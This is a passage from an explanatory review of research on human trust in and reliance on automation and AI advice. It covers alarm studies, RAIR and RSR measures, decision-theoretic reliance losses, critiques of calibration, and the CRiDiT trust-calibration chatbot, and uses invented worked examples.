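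False alarms mainly reduce compliance, while missed dangers mainly reduce reliance in this narrow sense, so a single score for both can hide the difference between them. In Huegli and colleagues' 2022 data, all three correlations between trust and compliance were negative (−.03 to −.22) and all three between trust and narrow reliance were positive (.13 to .20), so they average to almost zero. However, other papers in Patton's table found clearly positive correlations between trust and compliance, up to .45, so this pattern is not general.

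Experiments with alarms can also test whether trust, as measured by people's ratings, mediates part of the effect of an alarm's reliability on their behaviour. If it does, a more reliable alarm increases trust, and the increased trust leads people to agree with the alarm more often.

In *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, Chancey tested whether trust explains how a system's reliability affects people's responses to it. Forty-four people performed a simulated flight task while responding to a signalling system. The system was right 90% of the time in some sessions and 60% in others, and its errors were mainly false alarms for some participants and mainly misses for others. According to the 2015 article based on this work, which has the same title, the experimenters measured trust halfway through the session so that the ratings came before the behaviour they were supposed to explain. Trust partly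 mediated the effect of reliability on how often people agreed with the system, but not its effect on how quickly they reacted.

*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016) used a similar task with 88 people, divided into high-risk and low-risk groups. False alarms affected only compliance and misses affected only narrow reliance, as Meyer's distinction predicts. Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but the evidence favoured no mediation between misses and narrow reliance. Chancey and Handley concluded that the two behaviours do not reflect two types of trust, one in the alerts and the other in the silence. When they analysed particular components of trust, such as trust in the system's purpose, they found mediation only in the high-risk group. They propose that trust mediates behaviour only when people face a clear choice and relying on the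 system carries some risk.

### When the link should be stronger

Hoff and Bashir proposed similar conditions in their 2015 review. According to Patton, they argued that trust and reliance are less closely related when operators have little freedom to decide or cannot judge how much the automation is helping them. If a supervisor orders everyone to use a system, differences in trust cannot produce differences in use. Operators who can't tell whether the system helps have little basis for acting on their trust. Hoff and Bashir added that effort, time pressure, the available alternatives and the operator's physical condition can change reliance while trust stays the same.

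Two recent studies suggest that trust does not always strongly predict reliance, even when people can choose whether to use automation. In Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, 17 US Army aviators each completed four simulator trials of about five minutes. They managed four tasks at once and could switch on automation for any of them. Neither their general tendency to trust automation nor their trust after each trial predicted how long they used it. The type of task mattered much more. In the 68 trials, aviators chose to automate resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times. They also followed more of the system's prompts to switch on automation when their workload was higher.

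The aviators may not have met Hoff and Bashir's other condition. They used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable, and although using it improved their scores, it did not make the work feel easier. They may not have noticed how much it helped, but Ranes and colleagues did not ask them. The study also had only 17 participants. In a sample that small, a simple correlation must reach about .48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed one as small as Patton's average.

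For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems and described where they usually went for help. They trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of appearing incompetent. They were sceptical of AI but used it heavily because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One student called AI "terrible at math" but said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

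This is a clear case of reliance without much trust, and it supports Hoff and Bashir's point about alternatives. The students used AI voluntarily, but asking a person was socially uncomfortable, and at night nobody was available. One student also mentioned being able to check the AI's answers privately, which makes heavy use of a distrusted source more reasonable. But Pal and colleagues asked students about their habits and did not log their use of AI. They also compared two sources of help, so their interviews cannot show whether a student who came to trust AI more would use it more.

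### Consequences for measurement

Researchers therefore cannot use a trust questionnaire in place of a record of behaviour, or the reverse. They often treat the two as interchangeable anyway, and Patton names five papers published between 2009 and 2022 that do. Ranes and colleagues call the aviators' use of automation "behavioral trust", even though they found no relationship between that use and the trust the aviators reported. Under this terminology, an overloaded aviator who accepts a prompt to automate a task counts as showing more trust, even if only the workload has changed.

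People answering questionnaires may not distinguish trust from related judgements. In a study by Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 people in the UK rated an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. They separately rated how much they trusted each assessment, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was, but their ratings hardly distinguished between the three. A high trust score may therefore be little more than an estimate of accuracy. The study did not test whether participants would follow the system's advice.

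To find out whether trust affects reliance, researchers need to record both repeatedly for the same people, along with self-confidence and workload. Trust is worth measuring even when it does not change how much people use a system. Patton points out that an operator who has to depend on a system they distrust may feel more stress and watch it more closely, which leaves less attention for other tasks.

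## When is reliance on AI advice appropriate, and how is it measured?

A ship's officer who relies on an autopilot makes one decision that covers hours of its behaviour. Someone who takes advice from an AI, such as a doctor reading scans, gets a separate recommendation for each case and can follow some and reject others. Researchers who study AI advice therefore tend to ask whether people followed the right recommendations, rather than whether they trusted the whole system the right amount. Reliance is usually defined as appropriate when a person follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice.

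*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2024) found no single definition of appropriate trust and reports that people often confuse it with appropriate reliance. It also describes an early sign of the difference, a 1994 study in which Bauhs and Cooke gave users information about an expert system. The information helped them calibrate their confidence in the system's reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice.

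### Warranted trust

A person's trust can match a system's capability by luck. Suppose two people put 90% trust in a system that is right 90% of the time, one because they have checked its past answers and the other because they like its confident tone. Both are calibrated, but if the system got worse, only the first would have a reason to notice. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) counts trust as warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers can test this by making the system more or less trustworthy and seeing whether people's trust changes.

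They also argue that trust is always in a particular "contract", a specific thing the user expects the system to do. Often the contract is that the model's answers will be correct. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions with 50% accuracy, no better than a coin. If an explanation shows that the model does well on some kinds of case and badly on others, a user can still sensibly trust it on the first kind. On this view, trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell its correct cases from its incorrect ones. This resembles Lee and See's resolution, applied to individual recommendations.

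### Recording the answer before the advice

A simple way to measure appropriate reliance is to count how often people end up agreeing with correct advice and disagreeing with incorrect advice. This count includes many cases in which the advice made no difference, because the person would have given the same answer anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, avoid the problem with a procedure from research on human advisers. The participant answers, sees the advice and then answers again. Schemmer and colleagues keep only the cases in which either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both, and calculate two shares:

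- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who never follows it has the reverse. To score 100% on both, a person would have to recognise every error, their own and the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will do this in practice, because some errors are random and leave no pattern to detect. They note that if all errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the AI.

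They also give an ethical reason for recording the first answer. A doctor who misses a cancer because of bad advice is in a different position from one who would have missed it anyway, and we cannot tell the two apart from the final answer alone.

The procedure changes the task, because people who have already committed to an answer may think harder about the advice or cling to their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues therefore treat their measure as an approximation of how people behave when they see the advice straight away.

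### One hundred invented cases

In this invented example, a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions, sees the AI's answer to each and then gives a final answer.

| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | What the person does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switches in 30 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Keeps their own answer in 8 | 8 |
| Right | Right | 30 | Keeps the shared answer | 30 |
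| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the shared answer | 0 |

RAIR is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and RSR is 8 out of 20, or 40%. The person would have been right 50% of the time alone, and the AI is right 70% of the time. With the advice, the person is right 68% of the time, which is much better than deciding alone but slightly worse than always following the AI.

This person follows wrong advice in 22 of the 30 cases where the AI is wrong, an over-reliance rate of 73%. But in 10 of those 22 cases, they had already chosen the same wrong answer. In the 20 cases where their first answer was right, they follow wrong advice 12 times, a rate of 60%. The gap between the two rates depends on how often the person and the AI make the same mistakes. If there were another 20 questions on which both gave the same wrong answer, the first rate would rise to 84% (42 of 50), while the second would stay at 60%.

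Schemmer and colleagues use RAIR and RSR to measure how appropriate reliance is. For the task as a whole, they count reliance as appropriate if the person with advice does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The person in the example does not meet this standard because, compared with copying the AI, they gain 8 correct answers by keeping their own and lose 10 by rejecting good advice.

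Under this pass mark, a person can fail even when they rely on the AI as well as possible. If the AI is right whenever the person is, and in other cases too, the person can do no better than always follow it. That would only match the AI's accuracy, which is not enough to pass.

### An experiment on explanations

Schemmer and colleagues recruited 200 people online and analysed the results of 199. Each participant judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. After each initial answer, one group saw the AI's prediction, and the other saw both the prediction and highlighting on the words that had influenced it most. Participants earned 12 cents for every correct decision.

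| | Prediction only | Prediction and highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.59% | 38.87% |
| RSR | 71.87% | 69.45% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.50% | 53.85% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.94% | 56.30% |

The increase in RAIR was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the small fall in RSR was not (p = 0.54). Accuracy rose by 2.45 percentage points with highlighting and fell by 1.56 without it, a significant difference. Neither group did better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Highlighting had no detectable effect on trust, although participants who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. This is consistent with trust making people follow advice more often without helping them choose which advice to follow.

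Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations reduced under-reliance. They also conclude that people did not simply follow the AI more often, because RSR would then have fallen significantly. This second conclusion is weaker, because RSR did fall slightly and the study could easily have failed to detect a real drop of a few points. If participants' first answers were about equally accurate whether the AI was right or wrong, each person's RAIR and RSR were each calculated from about four reviews.

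The choice of reviews also makes the low RAIR harder to interpret. The AI was 86% accurate on the full task, but the experimenters selected reviews so that it was right on exactly half of those each participant saw, and they did not tell participants how accurate it was. Schemmer and colleagues call a RAIR of about 30% "severe" under-reliance, but participants who suspected that the AI was no more accurate than they were would have been right.

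### How often people rely, and on which cases

RAIR and RSR describe what happened, but they do not show how well the person could have done. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and must choose between the person's first answer and the AI's. Their account uses five quantities:

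1. The reliance level is the probability that the person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. In the 100 cases it is 42 out of 60, or 70%.
2. The baseline is the better result of always following the AI and always following the person, here 70%.
3. The benchmark is the best expected result from choosing case by case. If the available information fully reveals who is right, it is 90%, because nobody can rescue the 10 cases in which both are wrong.
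4. The constrained benchmark is the best result for a rational decision-maker who has to follow the AI as often as the person did. Following it in 42 disagreements means accepting all 40 correct recommendations and 2 incorrect ones, which gives 88%.
5. The person's actual result is 68%.

The person therefore loses 2 points by relying slightly too often (90 minus 88) and 20 points by relying in the wrong cases (88 minus 68). Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss. They divide each by the benchmark minus the baseline, here 20 points, to get 0.10 and 1.00. The total exceeds 1 because the person did worse than the baseline.

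The benchmark depends on what the person could have known. Suppose the questions concern photographs, and the only clue to who is right is whether the photograph is sharp. Of the 60 disagreements, 36 involve sharp photographs and 24 involve blurred ones. The AI is right in 32 of the sharp cases and 8 of the blurred ones, so the best policy is to follow it only on sharp photographs.

| | Information reveals who is right | Information reveals only sharpness |
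|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 90% | 78% |
| Constrained benchmark | 88% | 76% |
| Person's result | 68% | 68% |
| Reliance loss | 2 points (0.10) | 2 points (0.25) |
| Discrimination loss | 20 points (1.00) | 8 points (1.00) |

The person behaved identically in both columns, but in the second, no one could have avoided most of what looked like poor judgement.

Guo and colleagues developed this account partly to resolve a contradiction. A person who does worse than the AI alone seems to under-rely on it, since following it more often would have helped. Yet researchers who count the mistakes often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance. The invented person shows signs of both, with 12 mistakes from accepting wrong advice and 10 from rejecting correct advice. Separating the two losses shows that this person relies on the AI at nearly the right rate but chooses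 poorly when to do so.

Guo and colleagues then reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI advice. Explanations had not improved their results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis found that people did rely on the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance much less than relying on the wrong recommendations did. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, also on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from considering the participants' answers as well. In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether a defendant would be re-arrested. Those who recorded a first answer before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it immediately,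 but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is a different piece of text. The main reanalysis treats each outcome as though the case's details fully revealed it, as in the left-hand column above, so it can exaggerate discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases, supported the same conclusions.

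Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers should judge a participant's choice by what the participant knew and by a scoring rule the participant had seen. By their reasoning, a person who takes an umbrella after a forecast of rain has not made a mistake just because the day stays dry. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flawed decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best choice. Schemmer and colleagues' participants knew how the experiment would pay them, but not how accurate the AI was, so they could not have calculated how often to follow it.

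### Competing definitions in published studies

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review that Muhammad Raees and Konstantinos Papangelis published in April 2026, shows that researchers are far from agreeing on a measure. They selected 22 experiments from 729 search results and sorted them by their definition of appropriate reliance. Ten studies took what they call the traditional view, comparing only the advice and the final answer. Another ten used RAIR and RSR. The remaining two took the "dominance" view of Cabitza and colleagues, assessing whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental.

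The definitions differ most when both the person and the AI are wrong. If the person keeps the wrong answer, this counts as over-reliance under the traditional view, is left out of RAIR and RSR, and counts as "detrimental reliance" under the dominance view. The term "over-reliance" also varies in meaning. When a person is first wrong and switches to correct advice, this is "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view but appropriate reliance under the other two definitions. Two studies can therefore report different rates of over-reliance for identical behaviour, such as the 73% and 60% in the invented example.

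Seven attempts to improve reliance had positive effects, five had negative effects and six had no explicit effect. The more successful ones included second opinions and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a case before they accept the advice. Examples as explanations and displays of the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect. These counts are a rough guide at best, because they combine different measures and include circumstances such as task difficulty as well as attempts to improve reliance.

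The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, and seven studies used a simulated AI. A novice may be unable to tell good advice from bad, whatever the interface shows them. An experienced doctor or lawyer may find this easier, or may reject good advice out of confidence in their own judgement, but these studies provide little evidence on this.

### Decisions without an answer key

All of these measures require someone to know the right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that many real decisions have no right answer. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is, in fact, shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The usual measures would still count the hiker's reliance as appropriate,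 because the hiker followed a correct recommendation.

Benk and Sokol distinguish small worlds, where people can list the possible states, outcomes and options, from large worlds, where they cannot. Calibration assumes a small world in three ways. Someone must be able to judge whether the advice is correct. The standard of correctness must stay the same, although advice can change what a person wants. The goals and options must already be fixed, although a hiker given AI advice could also wait, turn back or phone someone more experienced. In their view, deciding whether to trust the AI is only one strategy among several, and AI could also help people choose a strategy or work out their goals.

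Benk and Sokol consider the reply that calibration may need a better formal account, such as the one by Guo and colleagues. A decision theorist could give the hiker a scoring rule that values shelter and safety as well as speed, and judge the choice by the information available at the fork. Benk and Sokol answer that this assumes known values, rational updating and an optimal benchmark, all of which large worlds lack. They think the framework works only when the decision problem is already settled. They also take Hullman and colleagues' work to imply that studies without a well-defined problem can describe people's decisions but not rigorously evaluate them, and they object that this rules out evaluating the decisions of most interest.

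The hiking example only partly undermines calibration. In Jacovi and Miller's terms, the hiker's trust concerned the wrong contract, because the hiker trusted the tool to find the shorter path but needed it to find the safer one. But neither a trust score nor RAIR would reveal that mistake, so this part of the objection stands. Hullman and colleagues also limit their standard to controlled studies with an identifiable right answer, so the two sides disagree less about hotel reviews than about how much such experiments show about other decisions. Benk and Sokol offer no alternative measure. They would judge a decision by how well its structure represented the person's goals and whether the strategy was suitable, and they admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success.

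### Subtracting capability from trust

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) tried to calibrate trust during more open tasks like these. They built a chatbot that calculates a trust score for the user and a trustworthiness score for the system, both from 0 to 1, and subtracts the second from the first. A difference above a small threshold counts as over-trust, and one below the negative of that threshold counts as under-trust. Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, over 144 recorded steps.

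All 15 sessions were classified as under-trust at the start, before participants had used the chatbot. The system's starting score was 0.925, the underlying model's result on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions. The user's score came from a questionnaire with a 1-to-7 scale, converted to a 0-to-1 scale, and averaged 0.658. With thresholds of 0.06 to 0.08, a participant would have needed an average answer above 6 out of 7 to count as calibrated. Yet participants were fairly trusting, averaging about 5 out of 7 on their intention to trust the chatbot. Ding and colleagues also had not reversed the items about privacy concerns, so the questionnaire scored people who worried more about privacy as more trusting.

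The problem of units in Lee and See's graph had practical consequences in CRiDiT, because the chatbot's standard response to under-trust was to tell users, "You can rely on it to improve efficiency." Based on an exam score, it would have encouraged someone with sensible doubts about a chatbot's legal advice to drop them.

The gap between the user's score and the system's was also hard to interpret during a session. A hidden observer added flaws to some of the chatbot's answers and lowered its score by hand, but the user's score did not change in 16 of 25 such cases. Correcting an answer narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust by raising the system's score, but the user's score also rose in three of them. Ding and colleagues conclude that a calibration system should compare the evidence behind the scores, because the gap alone cannot show which score is wrong. For the next version,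 they suggest tasks in which users choose among options of independently known quality. That would suit a task like judging hotel reviews, but not the hiker's decision in the fog.
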